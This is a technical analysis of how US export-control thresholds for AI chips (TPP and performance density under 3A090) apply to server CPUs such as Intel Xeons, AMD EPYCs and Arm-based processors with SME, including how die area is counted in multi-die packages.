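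However, BIS did account for limits built into the hardware. In one example from the guide, a Sun server's chip had eight cores sharing one floating-point unit. The unit could accept a new instruction every cycle, but each core had to wait 26 cycles for its result before sending another, so BIS counted 8/26 of an operation per cycle instead of one. The same reasoning favours using the all-core turbo over multiplying the maximum turbo by all cores, and it would also support using a lower clock limit for AMX if the chip has one.

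AMD publishes APP values without the clock speeds used to calculate them, but the formula can be solved for clock speed. The table shows the results for five processors from AMD (2026), calculated with the number of operations per cycle appropriate to each design.

| Processor | Cores | Operations per cycle | APP | Implied clock (GHz) | Base and maximum boost (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7763 | 64 | 16 | 1.0752 | 3.50 | 2.45 and 3.5 |
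| EPYC 9654 | 96 | 16 | 1.705 | 3.70 | 2.4 and 3.7 |
| EPYC 4565P | 16 | 48 | 1.3132 | 5.70 | 4.3 and 5.7 |
| EPYC 9175F | 16 | 48 | 0.933 | 4.05 | 4.2 and 5.0 |
| EPYC 9965 | 192 | 48 | 5.391 | 1.95 | 2.25 and 3.7 |

For the 7763 and 9654, AMD evidently multiplied the maximum boost clock by the number of cores. This is the most literal reading of "maximum", but the 9654 cannot reach the resulting figure because AMD specifies only 3.55 GHz for that chip with all cores active.

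The last three processors use AMD's newer Zen 5 cores, for which the number of operations per cycle is less certain. Each core has two multiply-add units that each handle eight 64-bit numbers, which makes 32 operations per cycle. With that count, the 9965's APP implies a clock of about 2.93 GHz, but the 9175F's implies 6.07 GHz, more than 1 GHz above its maximum boost, so 32 cannot be right. With 48 operations, which would include the core's separate adders, the APP implies exactly the maximum boost for the 4565P and somewhat less than the base clock for the 9175F and 9965.

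AMD therefore seems to have used the maximum boost clock for some processors and a sustained clock for others, in the same document and under the same formula. At its maximum boost of 3.7 GHz, the 9965 would have an APP of 10.2 instead of 5.4.

Intel appears to have used low clocks too, at least for older processors. It publishes billions of floating-point operations per second (GFLOPS) alongside APP, and McCalpin compared some of these values with the clocks he knew. For the Xeon 8160 the match was exact:

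24 cores × 32 operations × 1.4 GHz = 1,075.2 GFLOPS

So Intel used the AVX-512 base clock, which is a third lower than the ordinary base clock of 2.1 GHz. At 2.1 GHz, the result would have been 1,612.8.

Intel's values for two other processors did not match what McCalpin expected at the AVX-512 base clock. The value for the Xeon Platinum 8380 was half what he expected, and the value for the Xeon Gold 5120 was double. He concluded that the table was not a reliable guide to peak performance. Errors of exactly a factor of two suggest that Intel miscounted the vector units rather than used a different clock, and McCalpin thought a miscount was likely for the 5120. A fourth value, for the Xeon D-2776NT, implies a clock of 1.8 GHz, which is also below the processor's base clock of 2.1 GHz.

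Intel may have changed its method since. According to its export metrics page, Intel last revised the Xeon values in September 2026 and takes the underlying specifications from its data sheets. The method is now harder to check because Intel no longer publishes the number of floating-point operations per cycle.

The APP figures show that companies working from nearly the same wording have used clocks at both ends of the range. They are weak evidence of how BIS would calculate TPP. A single processor is far below the APP control threshold, so neither company had much reason to choose the clock carefully and BIS had little reason to object. But the figures still give Intel a precedent. If Intel calculated TPP the way it seems to have calculated GFLOPS, with a clock below the base clock, the 6980P would have a TPP under 4194 and would not fall under 3A090.a.

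Intel could also remove the doubt by changing the product. In the APP guide, BIS told exporters to rate a computer by its performance as shipped if only the manufacturer or its authorised agent can unlock higher performance. If BIS applied the same rule to TPP, Intel could sell a version of the 6980P capped at 2.2 GHz while AMX is running. Its TPP would be 4614, and its die area would determine whether it fell under 3A090.b.

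## The calculation for Arm, AMD and other server CPUs without AMX

Without a matrix engine, even the largest server CPUs stay far below a TPP of 4800. AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965 reaches 1455 at its maximum boost clock, and Arm's 136-core AGI CPU reaches about 1030. The LX2, a Chinese processor with an SME matrix engine in each of its 304 Arm cores, exceeds 4800 with a TPP of 7680. Few other Arm server CPUs have SME so far. For those that do, the exporter has to count SME units rather than cores, because several cores may share one unit.

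### The rate of an SME unit

SME multiplies matrices using outer products. The processor loads one vector (a row of numbers in a register) from each matrix and multiplies every number in the first by every number in the second. It adds the products to a square grid of running totals, the accumulators, then repeats with the next pair of vectors.

Arm lets each chip designer choose the vector length L, in bits. An accumulator is 32 bits wide, so the grid has L/32 accumulators along each side. Four 8-bit integers fit in the same 32 bits, and the unit multiplies four pairs of them for each accumulator:

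MACs per instruction = 4 × (L/32)²

If the unit starts one instruction per cycle, its rate on 8-bit integers is:

| Vector length (bits) | Accumulators | MACs per cycle | Operations per cycle | TPP per unit at 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 1.024 |
| 256 | 64 | 256 | 512 | 4.096 |
| 512 | 256 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 16.384 |

A 512-bit SME unit therefore matches the throughput of an AMX engine. A 128-bit unit has one sixteenth of that throughput, because its grid is a quarter as wide and a quarter as tall. A processor's TPP depends on the width of its SME unit, so knowing that it supports SME is not enough to calculate it.

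An outer product takes several cycles, but the unit can start another before the first finishes if their results go to different accumulators. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on the LX2. With a vector length of 512 bits, the chip's accumulators occupy an array of 64 by 64 bytes, which has room for four grids of 32-bit totals. Software can switch between the grids to keep the unit busy, so one instruction per cycle is a reasonable assumption for a theoretical peak.

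As with AMX, 16-bit numbers give the same TPP, but only if the unit starts instructions at the same rate in both formats, which the LX2's unit does not do.

### Counting units instead of cores

According to xpu.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026), an AMX unit takes up 12% of the area of an Intel core, counting the core's first two levels of cache. A designer can save most of that area by having several cores share one unit.

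*SMEPilot* (Chen and Chen, 2026) compares three chips with SME. Apple's M4 Pro has two SME units for its ten performance cores. MediaTek's Dimensity 9500, a phone chip, has one for all eight cores. Only the server processor, Huawei's Kunpeng 920 72F8, has one per core.

Published per-core rates can obscure the fact that cores share a matrix unit. *CUTEv2* (2026), a proposal for a configurable matrix engine, lists 4 TOPS on 8-bit integers as the peak of a single M4 performance core. Multiplying this by the M4 Pro's ten performance cores gives a TPP of 320, but the chip's two matrix units can deliver only about 64. Neither figure matters for a laptop chip, but counting a shared unit once per core could change the classification of a server CPU. A 192-core processor running at 3 GHz would have a TPP of 9437 with a 512-bit unit in each core, but 1180 if every eight cores shared one.

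When cores share a matrix unit, it also matters more whether the exporter has to count the cores' vector units. In a Xeon, they would add 12.5% to the AMX total. On the M4 Pro, Chen and Chen measured 2.92 teraflops from the two SME units on 16-bit numbers, 1.85 from eight CPU cores, and 4.27 from both together. The combined figure is about 90% of the sum, so the two kinds of hardware can work at the same time. The cores therefore add far more than the 12.5% they would in a Xeon.

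The argument for adding the rates is stronger here than for a Xeon, because a shared SME unit lies outside any one core and so looks more like a separate processing unit in BIS's sense. A maker that advertised only the SME rate could still rely on BIS's reference to the highest claimed value.

### The LX2 and Huawei's Kunpeng

The LX2 powers LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that uses CPUs for all its calculations. Dongarra (2026) wrote in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* that every core has its own SME unit. He could not identify the chip's manufacturer or production process, although Tom's Hardware attributes the core design to Huawei. The processor uses up to 690 watts and has 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory in its package, as a data-centre GPU would.

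Dongarra and Tom's Hardware give peak rates for several data types, so TPP takes one multiplication:

| Data type | Peak per chip (trillions of operations per second) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 60.3 | 64 | 3859 |
| FP32 | 120.6 | 32 | 3859 |
| FP16 | 241.2 | 16 | 3859 |
| INT8 | 960 | 8 | 7680 |

The choice of data type determines the LX2's class, although it makes no difference for a Xeon. Calculated from its FP16 rate, the LX2 would fall in 3A090.b at most, but BIS requires using the highest result, which is well above 4800.

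The SME formula explains the gap. For FP64, the accumulators are 64 bits wide, so a 512-bit unit has an 8-by-8 grid and performs 128 operations per instruction. At one instruction per cycle, 304 units deliver 60.3 teraflops at 1.55 GHz. At the same clock, 2,048 operations per unit per cycle on 8-bit integers give 965 TOPS, close to the published 960. The FP16 and FP32 ratings are half of what the formula gives, so the unit apparently starts an instruction every second cycle in those formats. Wang and colleagues put the clock at 1.6 GHz, which would raise the TPP to 7969.

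These ratings also confirm that the cores do not share SME units. If each cluster of 38 cores shared one, the peak would be 38 times lower, and LineShine could not have sustained 2.198 exaflops (billion billion operations per second), about 80% of its theoretical peak, on the standard FP64 benchmark for supercomputers.

The LX2 is a Chinese chip, so its TPP does not prevent Chinese buyers from getting it. But if a company elsewhere built a similar processor from Arm cores, that processor would fall in the range of 3A090.a, unless the rule's wording excludes CPUs.

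TPP is harder to calculate for Huawei's Kunpeng processors. The name Kunpeng 920 covers several designs. The 48-core version in *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026) ran with NEON, Arm's older 128-bit vector instructions, while the 72F8 has SME. TPP depends heavily on core count and vector length, and Chen and Chen give neither for the 72F8. With a vector length of 512 bits, 40 cores at 2.5 GHz would reach a TPP of 1600. With 128 bits, it would take more than 500 cores at 3 GHz.

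The newer Kunpeng 950 is planned to have up to 192 cores, according to TechRadar's *Huawei is planning a 256-core CPU monster to take on AMD EPYC*. If each core had a 512-bit SME unit, the chip would reach a TPP of 4800 at 1.53 GHz. It is unclear whether the chip has SME.

### Arm server CPUs with SVE2 only

Most of the large Arm server CPUs outside China have SVE2, Arm's current vector instruction set, but no SME. They can still multiply small matrices within ordinary vector registers, using instructions Arm added in version 8.6 of its architecture, before it introduced SME.

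*Ozaki Scheme II Is Fast on CPUs Too* (2026), which uses these instructions on an Nvidia chip without SME, explains the arithmetic. The 8-bit integer instruction treats a 128-bit vector as a 2-by-8 block of numbers. It multiplies two such blocks to update a 2-by-2 grid of totals, each of which needs eight MACs, so one instruction performs 32 MACs, or 64 operations. An ordinary dot-product instruction of the same width performs half as many, so the matrix-multiply instruction sets the theoretical maximum.

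A core with four 128-bit vector units can perform up to 256 operations per cycle, which gives a TPP of 2.048 per gigahertz. That is one eighth of the AMX rate and equal to the rate of a Xeon core's AVX-512 units. It is also twice the rate of a 128-bit SME unit, so adding SME at that width would do little to raise such a core's peak performance.

Arm's AGI CPU, the first server processor that Arm sells as a finished chip, has 136 Neoverse V3 cores. According to Tom's Hardware's *Arm to sell its new AGI CPU in China*, Arm has not published its floating-point performance, so outsiders have to estimate TPP from the vector width. A reader commenting on the article cited Arm's documentation, in which a Neoverse V3 core has either two or four 128-bit vector units. The reader thought four was a safe bet and gave an all-core clock of 3.2 GHz. With four units, the result is:

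136 × 2.048 × 3.2 GHz = 891

At the chip's advertised 3.7 GHz, the TPP is 1031. Both figures are upper limits because they are based on all four units being able to start a matrix-multiply instruction every cycle. With two units, they would be half as large. The reader's estimate of 13.9 teraflops on 32-bit numbers corresponds to a TPP of only about 445 because it is based on ordinary vector instructions. Under any of these assumptions, the AGI CPU's TPP is well below 1600, which is consistent with Arm's plan to sell it in China.

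The same method works for the other Arm processors:

| Processor | Cores | Vector units per core | TPP per GHz | GHz for 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Grace | 72 | 4 × 128 bits | 147 | 10.9 |
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 6 × 128 bits | 270 | 5.92 |
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | 4 × 128 bits (assumed) | 279 | 5.74 |
| Fujitsu Monaka | 144 | 2 × 256 bits | 295 | 5.43 |
| AWS Graviton5 | 192 | 4 × 128 bits (assumed) | 393 | 4.07 |

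A ServeTheHome comparison gives the vector widths of Grace and Vera, and NVIDIA gives the same figure for Vera. Vera also supports FP8, which would raise its TPP only if the chip processed FP8 faster than 8-bit integers. Neither processor could approach a TPP of 1600 at a realistic clock speed.

Monaka's vectors are 256 bits wide (Fujitsu, 2025), wider than those of most Arm server CPUs. GamerTech's *Fujitsu Monaka* reports two 256-bit vector units per core, with support for 8-bit matrix multiplication. Doubling the width of a vector unit only doubles its rate, so these are equivalent to four 128-bit units. GamerTech lists a 350-watt version at 2.1 GHz and a 500-watt version at 2.9 GHz, which would have TPPs of 619 and 855. At 3.8 GHz, the maximum given in Fujitsu's *Optimized for High Performance and Energy Efficiency for AI*, the TPP would be 1121. Fujitsu's specifications for Monaka list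 SVE2 but not SME. Monaka's planned successor, Monaka-X, is due to have SME2, the second version of SME, so the result for Monaka may not apply to it.

The estimate for Graviton5, Amazon's server processor, is the least certain. It assumes that the cores have the same vector units as those of the AGI CPU. A vector-search benchmark that AMD ran to promote its processors provides some indirect support for this assumption. Graviton5 handled about 119,000 queries per second, against 316,000 for Intel's Xeon 6980P and 472,000 for the EPYC 9965. The gap is consistent with narrow vector units, although memory speed and software could also explain part of it.

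IBM's Power10 has a matrix engine in every core but still has a low TPP. According to *CUTEv2*, the engine shares registers with the vector unit and delivers 2 TOPS per core at 4 GHz on 8-bit integers. That is a TPP of 16 per core, so reaching 1600 would take 100 cores, far more than a Power10 has.

### AMD's EPYC processors

AMD's server CPUs have AVX-512 but no matrix engine. Each Zen 5 core in the EPYC 9965 has two 512-bit multiply-add units. A 512-bit vector holds 64 8-bit integers, so the core performs 128 MACs, or 256 operations, per cycle. This again gives a TPP of 2.048 per core and gigahertz, or 393 per gigahertz for all 192 cores:

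| Clock | GHz | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by AMD's APP figure | 1.95 | 767 |
| Base | 2.25 | 885 |
| Maximum boost | 3.7 | 1455 |

The core's separate adders do not count towards TPP because they cannot multiply. Under the less likely reading of AMD's APP figure, the clock would be 2.93 GHz and the TPP about 1150. The 9965 would need to run all cores at 4.07 GHz to reach a TPP of 1600, so the choice of clock does not change its classification.

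AMD's next generation comes closer to the thresholds. AMD's *Agentic AI* (July 2026) announced the EPYC 9006 series, code-named Venice, with Zen 6 cores. The largest model, the EPYC 9996, has 256 cores, a base clock of 2.55 GHz and a boost clock of 4.1 GHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump*. If each core does as many multiplications per cycle as a Zen 5 core, the TPP is 1337 at the base clock and 2150 at the boost clock.

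The 9996 reaches a TPP of 1600 at 3.05 GHz, which is between its two published clocks. It is the only Venice model that can reach 1600 on this assumption. The next highest, the 192-core EPYC 9966, has a TPP of 1573 at its boost clock of 4.0 GHz. Even with a TPP of 2150, the 9996 would fall under 3A090.b only if its performance density were at least 3.2, which would require an applicable die area of 672 mm² or less.

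The rate per core could be higher in Zen 6. StorageReview confirms that Venice has AVX-512, but AMD's roadmap also includes "more AI pipelines", according to Overclock3D's *AMD and Intel confirm “ACE” AI Compute Extensions for x86*. If AMD doubled the rate on 8-bit integers, the 9996 would have a TPP of 2674 at its base clock and 4299 at its boost clock, both above 2400 but below 4800.

AMD's benchmarks show little sign of a doubling. In the vector-search test, the 9996 was 1.59 times as fast as the 9965, and the increases in core count and base clock alone would account for a factor of 1.51. However, the test doesn't measure 8-bit multiplication, so it can't rule out faster hardware for that.

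### Xeons with efficiency cores

Intel also sells Xeons with only efficiency cores, the smaller of its two core types. These cores have no AMX. The Xeon 6980E+, which Intel launched in the second quarter of 2026, has 264 of them, more than twice the 6980P's core count.

For vector arithmetic, the 6980E+ relies on AVX2, whose registers are 256 bits wide. It also supports Deep Learning Boost, Intel's name for its 8-bit dot-product instructions. Each such instruction performs 32 MACs. If a core can start two per cycle, it performs 128 operations, for a TPP of 1.024 per gigahertz. At the all-core turbo of 2.7 GHz, the whole processor has:

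264 × 1.024 × 2.7 GHz = 730

The 6980P has a TPP of 6711 at its all-core turbo, more than nine times that of the 6980E+, with fewer than half the cores. The Xeon 6990E, which AMD names as the Intel processor with the most threads, has 288 threads. With one thread per core, as in the 6980E+, it would need to run at 5.43 GHz to reach 1600. Even if the efficiency cores could start four dot-product instructions per cycle, the 6980E+ would reach only 1460 at 2.7 GHz.

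### A shared matrix extension for x86

AMD's position could change when it adopts AI Compute Extensions (ACE), a set of matrix instructions that it developed with Intel. Both companies make processors that use the x86 instruction set, and they coordinate new features through a joint advisory group. In 2025, AMD presented ACE as a standard for matrix multiplication on machines from laptops to data-centre servers. Both companies have committed to supporting it in future CPUs. HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions* links ACE to AMD's Zen 7, the generation after Venice.

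ACE works much like SME. Each instruction takes two 512-bit vectors, treats each as a 16-by-4 block of 8-bit integers, and updates a 16-by-16 grid of totals. Updating each total takes four MACs, so one instruction performs 1,024 MACs, a figure TweakTown also reports. This is 16 times as many as an AVX-512 dot-product instruction performs. ACE keeps the totals in the tile registers that Intel defined for AMX but takes its inputs from vector registers. Software written for AMX will not run on ACE unchanged.

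These figures do not yet determine a TPP, because the ACE specification does not say how many cycles an instruction may take. As xpu.pub points out, a designer could build enough multipliers to fill the whole grid at once or only enough for one row at a time. A row needs 64 MACs, which a single AVX-512 unit can already perform in one cycle. For a 256-core processor at 3 GHz, the choice makes an eightfold difference:

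| Implementation | Operations per core per cycle | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Existing AVX-512 multipliers, two units per core | 256 | 1573 |
| Full grid in one cycle | 2,048 | 12,583 |

xpu.pub expects the cheaper design, which would add about 3% to the die area and speed up AI models only modestly. Its reasoning is that software has to move results out of the tile registers one row at a time, so faster multipliers would spend much of their time waiting.

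That argument is weaker for large matrices, because the processor adds many products to each total before moving the result. The LX2 also moves its results one row or column at a time, yet each of its cores still has a full grid of multipliers. AMD's roadmap lists a "new Matrix Engine" for Zen 7, which suggests more than a reuse of existing hardware. If AMD builds the full grid into each core, a 256-core EPYC would reach 4800 at 1.14 GHz.

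ACE also introduces instructions for 4-bit numbers. These would raise the TPP only if a processor handled them more than twice as fast as 8-bit numbers, since they have half the bit length.

### The processors ranked

The ranking below applies the highest clock listed by each maker or reviewer to all cores. This probably overstates the TPP of every processor except the LX2, whose figure comes from its published rate. For Graviton5, Vera and Grace, the ranking assumes 4.0 GHz, which is higher than the AGI CPU's 3.7 GHz and Monaka's 3.8 GHz. It omits the Kunpeng models because their vector length is unknown. A chip that reaches a threshold below 4800 TPP is controlled only if its performance density is also high enough.

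| Processor | Cores | Matrix engine | Clock (GHz) | TPP | 1600 | 2400 | 4800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LX2 | 304 | SME | 1.55 | 7680 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AMD EPYC 9996 | 256 | None | 4.1 | 2150 | Yes | No | No |
| AMD EPYC 9966 | 192 | None | 4.0 | 1573 | No | No | No |
| AWS Graviton5 | 192 | None | 4.0 (assumed) | 1573 | No | No | No |
| AMD EPYC 9965 | 192 | None | 3.7 | 1455 | No | No | No |
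| Fujitsu Monaka | 144 | None | 3.8 | 1121 | No | No | No |
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | None | 4.0 (assumed) | 1081 | No | No | No |
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | None | 3.7 | 1031 | No | No | No |
| Intel Xeon 6980E+ | 264 | None | 3.2 | 865 | No | No | No |
| Nvidia Grace | 72 | None | 4.0 (assumed) | 590 | No | No | No |

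## Die area and performance density in multi-die packages

Nine large Xeons launched between 2023 and 2025 all fall under the AI chip controls at their all-core turbo clocks, four under 3A090.a and five under 3A090.b. At their base clocks, four fall under 3A090.b and five under neither class. Die area affects these results only when TPP is below 4800. The exporter has to include nearly all the silicon in the package in the die area, even dies that do no matrix multiplication, so a Xeon's performance density is well below that of a data-centre GPU.

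### Why a package counts as one chip

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. It normally cannot be larger than about 858 mm², the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. Chipmakers therefore build big processors from several dies, often called chiplets, and connect them inside one package. This also lets them use a different manufacturing process for each die.

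The Xeon 6980P contains five dies. Three compute dies hold the cores, cache and memory controllers, and two I/O dies connect the processor to other devices. In the two previous generations, Intel kept the I/O circuits on the same dies as the cores (The Next Platform, 2024).

3A090 applies to integrated circuits. BIS does not state in the entry that a package with several dies counts as one circuit, but the wording makes little sense otherwise. BIS defines applicable die area as the area of "logic dies", in the plural, and a note to 3A090 refers to the examples of integrated circuits under 3A001.a, which include multichip and three-dimensional ones. In its January 2025 rule, BIS described software for integrating several dies into a "multi-chip" integrated circuit and told manufacturers to add up the transistors in the "final packaged IC".

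BIS sometimes also uses the term for a single die, so the wording alone doesn't settle the question. But counting each die separately would produce odd results. The 6980P has 128 cores on three compute dies, so at least one die has 43 active cores. At the all-core turbo of 3.2 GHz, that die has a TPP of 2254. Its area is reportedly about 598 mm², which gives a density of 3.77 and puts it in 3A090.b. The whole processor has a TPP of 6711 at the same clock and falls under 3A090.a. At the base clock, the die's TPP would be 1409, too low for either class.

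If BIS accepted this method, a designer could avoid any threshold by dividing a chip into enough pieces. BIS had already warned of something similar in January 2025, when it said a customer could order dies that look harmless to the foundry and then have another company package them into a product above the 3A090 limits.

### What BIS has said about area

On 29 December 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed whether "logic die" excludes SRAM, the fast memory used for a processor's caches. It said that if a die's parts cannot be separated, the exporter must count the whole die, including any SRAM. This makes a considerable difference for a Xeon such as the 6980P, which has 504 MB of shared cache spread over its compute dies.

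The same answer implies that disabled cores count towards the area. Intel disables some cores on its dies because they are defective or to create a cheaper model. Those cores add nothing to TPP, but the exporter must still count the die's full area.

BIS was also asked about chips that use non-planar transistors only in some parts. It said it knew of no single logic die that combines different transistor types. For packages with chiplets, it told exporters to count each logic chiplet that uses a non-planar architecture and leave out the planar ones.

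If one logic die is stacked on another, the exporter counts the area of both, even though together they take up no more room in the package than one. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed next to a processor, does not count because BIS regards it as memory rather than logic.

*Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes FAQs like these as informative but not binding, and advises companies to confirm an interpretation with BIS before relying on it. The underlying definition has been stable, however. BIS (2025) corrected 3A090 in February 2025, but the correction concerned the licence requirement, not the calculation.

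### Applying the answers to each part of a package

| Part | Does its area count? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die | Yes, including cache and disabled cores | BIS's answer on whole dies |
| I/O die on a FinFET process | Yes | The definition |
| I/O die on a planar process | No | BIS's answer on chiplets |
| Base die containing FinFET logic | Yes, in addition to the dies on top | BIS's answer on stacking |
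| Bridge or interposer with wiring only | No | The definition |
| Base die with wiring and a few circuits | Unclear | None |
| Stacked cache die | Unclear | BIS's answers point both ways |
| High-bandwidth memory | No | BIS's answer on HBM |

In a planar transistor, the gate that switches the current lies flat on the silicon. In a FinFET, it wraps around a raised fin. Intel (2026) dates its introduction of FinFETs to 2011, so even a process that is several generations old can be non-planar. Intel makes the I/O dies of the 6980P on one such process, Intel 7. Intel's newest process, 18A, surrounds the channel with the gate on all sides. This is also non-planar, so dies made on 18A are still included in the calculation.

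The natural reading of the definition includes I/O dies, although BIS does not mention them by name. The definition does not require a die to contribute to TPP. An exporter might argue that I/O dies aren't logic dies, because much of their area consists of analogue circuits that send and receive signals. But slides by Intel (2023) show that the I/O part of Xeon 6 also includes accelerators and a section of the on-chip network, both of which are digital logic.

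In some processors, the compute dies sit on top of a larger base die. Intel calls this arrangement Foveros and used it in the laptop processor Meteor Lake. How to count a base die depends on what it contains. Intel's Clearwater Forest server processors, which have only efficiency cores, keep shared cache and memory controllers in their base dies. Those base dies are logic dies, as are the compute dies above them, so the area of both levels counts.

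A base die may instead contain only wiring. Examples include the passive interposers under many GPUs and Intel's EMIB bridges, small pieces of silicon that connect neighbouring dies in a Xeon. Even if a company made such a part in a factory that also produces FinFETs, it would not be a logic die, because it has no transistors. A base die that is mostly wiring but has a few active circuits, for example to regulate power, is harder to classify. BIS has set no minimum amount of logic, so under a literal reading the entire die would count, even if the circuits occupy only a small part of it.

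It is even harder to say whether stacked cache dies count toward the die area. AMD sells some EPYC processors with an additional die of SRAM attached to each compute die. If the same SRAM were part of the compute die, the exporter would have to count it. As a separate die, it resembles HBM, which BIS leaves out because it is memory. But AMD's supplier makes the cache die on a FinFET process designed for logic, and the die contains control circuits as well as memory cells. This doesn't affect AMD's current processors, because their TPP is too low for density to matter.

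An HBM stack normally has a control die below its memory layers, and some makers of the latest generation use a FinFET process for it. BIS's answer was to exclude "all this area", which covers the control die as well as the memory layers. In the January 2025 rule, BIS also treated HBM attached to a control die as HBM. The stacks in Intel's Xeon Max, a 4th-generation variant with 64 GB of HBM, therefore add nothing to its die area.

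Where it is unclear whether a die counts toward the area, leaving it out is safer for the exporter, because a smaller area gives a higher performance density, which can only move the chip into a stricter class. For TPP, the cautious choice is to count more, for example by including the vector units. If an exporter overstates both TPP and die area, the two errors partly cancel out in the performance density.

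### How large the dies are

Intel does not publish die sizes for these Xeons, so outsiders have to rely on estimates:

| Processors | Dies | Total area |
|---|---|---|
| 4th generation, large models | 4 × about 400 mm² | 1,600 mm² |
| 5th generation, large models | 2 × about 763 mm² | 1,526 mm² |
| Xeon 6, up to 86 cores | 2 compute dies of 598 mm², 2 I/O dies of 241 mm² | 1,678 mm² |
| Xeon 6, up to 128 cores | 3 compute dies of 598 mm², 2 I/O dies of 241 mm² | 2,276 mm² |

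The die counts in Xeon 6 are well established. SemiAccurate's *Intel Launches 8-Channel Granite Rapids as Xeon 6 6700/6500* (2025) lists the same combinations as The Next Platform. Xeon 6 also comes in smaller versions with a single compute die.

The sizes of the Xeon 6 dies are much less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Accidentally Revealed a CPU, Then Pulled it From Public View* traces the figure of 241 mm² to a user on X, who measured a photograph from an Intel promotional video. The user estimated the compute die in the photograph at 578 mm² and warned that the low resolution left a significant margin of error. The article also gives 598 mm² for the compute die of the Xeon 6 models with performance cores, without naming a source.

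The photograph may not show one of those models. Tom's Hardware thought it was more likely to be Sierra Forest, a Xeon with efficiency cores. Intel uses the same I/O dies in both families, so the difference matters little for them.

An exporter doesn't need to measure the dies, because Intel knows their exact areas and a distributor can ask for them. A company that wants to use License Exception NAC has to state the chip's performance density in its notification. If it did not design the chip and lacks the figure, it can authorise BIS to contact the maker. BIS expects that it usually won't need to, because it will probably have the information already.

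### Three worked examples

The Xeon 8592+ has 64 cores on two dies. Its performance density at the base clock of 1.9 GHz and the all-core turbo of 2.9 GHz is:

1992 ÷ 1,526 = 1.31

3041 ÷ 1,526 = 1.99

At the base clock, the chip falls outside 3A090.b because its performance density is far below the 3.2 threshold for chips with a TPP under 2400. At the all-core turbo, its TPP is above 2400, so the density threshold drops to 1.6, which the chip meets, and 3A090.b applies.

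The change comes at 2.33 GHz, where the performance density reaches 1.6. The TPP reaches 2400 at 2.29 GHz, but the density there is only 1.57. The result at the all-core turbo does not depend on a precise die size, because the dies would have to be 25% larger than reported to bring the density below 1.6.

The 4th-generation Xeon 8480+ has 56 cores, a base clock of 2.0 GHz and an all-core turbo of 3.0 GHz. Its TPP is 1835 at the base clock and 2753 at the all-core turbo. With a die area of 1,600 mm², its performance density is 1.15 at the base clock and 1.72 at the all-core turbo, so using the turbo clock moves it, too, from uncontrolled to 3A090.b. The margin is narrower here, since the density at the all-core turbo would be 1.60, the threshold, if each of the four dies measured 430 mm² instead of 400.

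The Xeon 6980P has a density of 1.84 at its base clock:

4194 ÷ 2,276 = 1.84

At the base clock, the 6980P falls under 3A090.b instead of 3A090.a, so it is still subject to the AI chip controls. At the all-core turbo, its TPP of 6711 puts it in 3A090.a regardless of its performance density, which is 2.95.

With the estimated die sizes, the 6980P's class depends on the clock as follows:

| Clock used in the calculation | Class |
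|---|---|
| Below 1.74 GHz | Neither |
| 1.74 GHz to below 2.29 GHz | 3A090.b |
| 2.29 GHz or more | 3A090.a |

A version of the 6980P that Intel capped at 2.2 GHz while AMX is running would have a density of 2.03 and would therefore fall under 3A090.b. To take the 6980P out of both classes, Intel would have to justify a clock about 13% below the base clock. A reduction of a third, like the one Intel apparently used for the Xeon 8160's GFLOPS figure, would bring the 6980P to about 1.33 GHz and a density of 1.23.

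### Results for nine Xeons

All the 6900-series processors in the table below have the same five dies, however many cores are active. The 6787P has two compute dies. The 6747P probably does too, because its 288 MB of cache is more than Intel offers on models with 48 cores and one compute die.

| Processor | Area (mm²) | Density at base clock | Class at base clock | Density at all-core turbo | Class at all-core turbo |
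|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6980P | 2,276 | 1.84 | 3A090.b | 2.95 | 3A090.a |
| 6979P | 2,276 | 1.81 | 3A090.b | 2.76 | 3A090.a |
| 6972P | 2,276 | 1.66 | 3A090.b | 2.42 | 3A090.a |
| 6952P | 2,276 | 1.45 | Neither | 2.21 | 3A090.a |
| 6960P | 2,276 | 1.40 | Neither | 1.97 | 3A090.b |
| 6787P | 1,678 | 1.68 | 3A090.b | 2.69 | 3A090.b |
| 6747P | 1,678 | 1.27 | Neither | 1.78 | 3A090.b |
| 8592+ | 1,526 | 1.31 | Neither | 1.99 | 3A090.b |
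| 8480+ | 1,600 | 1.15 | Neither | 1.72 | 3A090.b |

Clock speed changes the 6952P's classification the most. It is free of the AI chip controls at its base clock but falls in the stricter class at its all-core turbo. The 6787P is the only one of the nine CPUs that stays in the same class at both clocks.

Two of the base-clock results are too close to the threshold to be certain, because the die areas are estimated partly from a blurry photograph. The 6972P would drop out of 3A090.b if its total die area were 4% larger than estimated, and the 6787P if it were 5% larger. Intel also lists a 400-watt profile for the 6972P with a base clock of 2.0 GHz instead of 2.4. Using the lower clock would reduce its performance density to 1.38, although BIS's older guidance on APP suggests that an exporter has to use the fastest mode.

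Counting the vector units as well as AMX would raise every density by 12.5%. At the base clock, this would reclassify only the 6952P, whose density would rise from 1.45 to 1.63, putting it in 3A090.b. At the all-core turbo, the 6960P would join the 6787P in 3A090.a because its TPP would also exceed 4800.

### What leaving out the I/O dies would change

If BIS decided that I/O dies were not logic dies, the area of the 6900 series would shrink from 2,276 to 1,794 mm² and every density would rise by 27%. The 6980P would have a density of 2.34 at its base clock and remain in 3A090.b. Two other processors would change class at the base clock:

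| Processor | Density with I/O dies | Density without I/O dies | Change of class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6952P | 1.45 | 1.84 | Neither to 3A090.b |
| 6960P | 1.40 | 1.78 | Neither to 3A090.b |

At the all-core turbo, no processor's class would change. The four processors with a TPP above 4800 are in 3A090.a in any case, and the others already have a density above 1.6. Among the others, the 6787P would have the highest density, at 3.77, well below 5.92.

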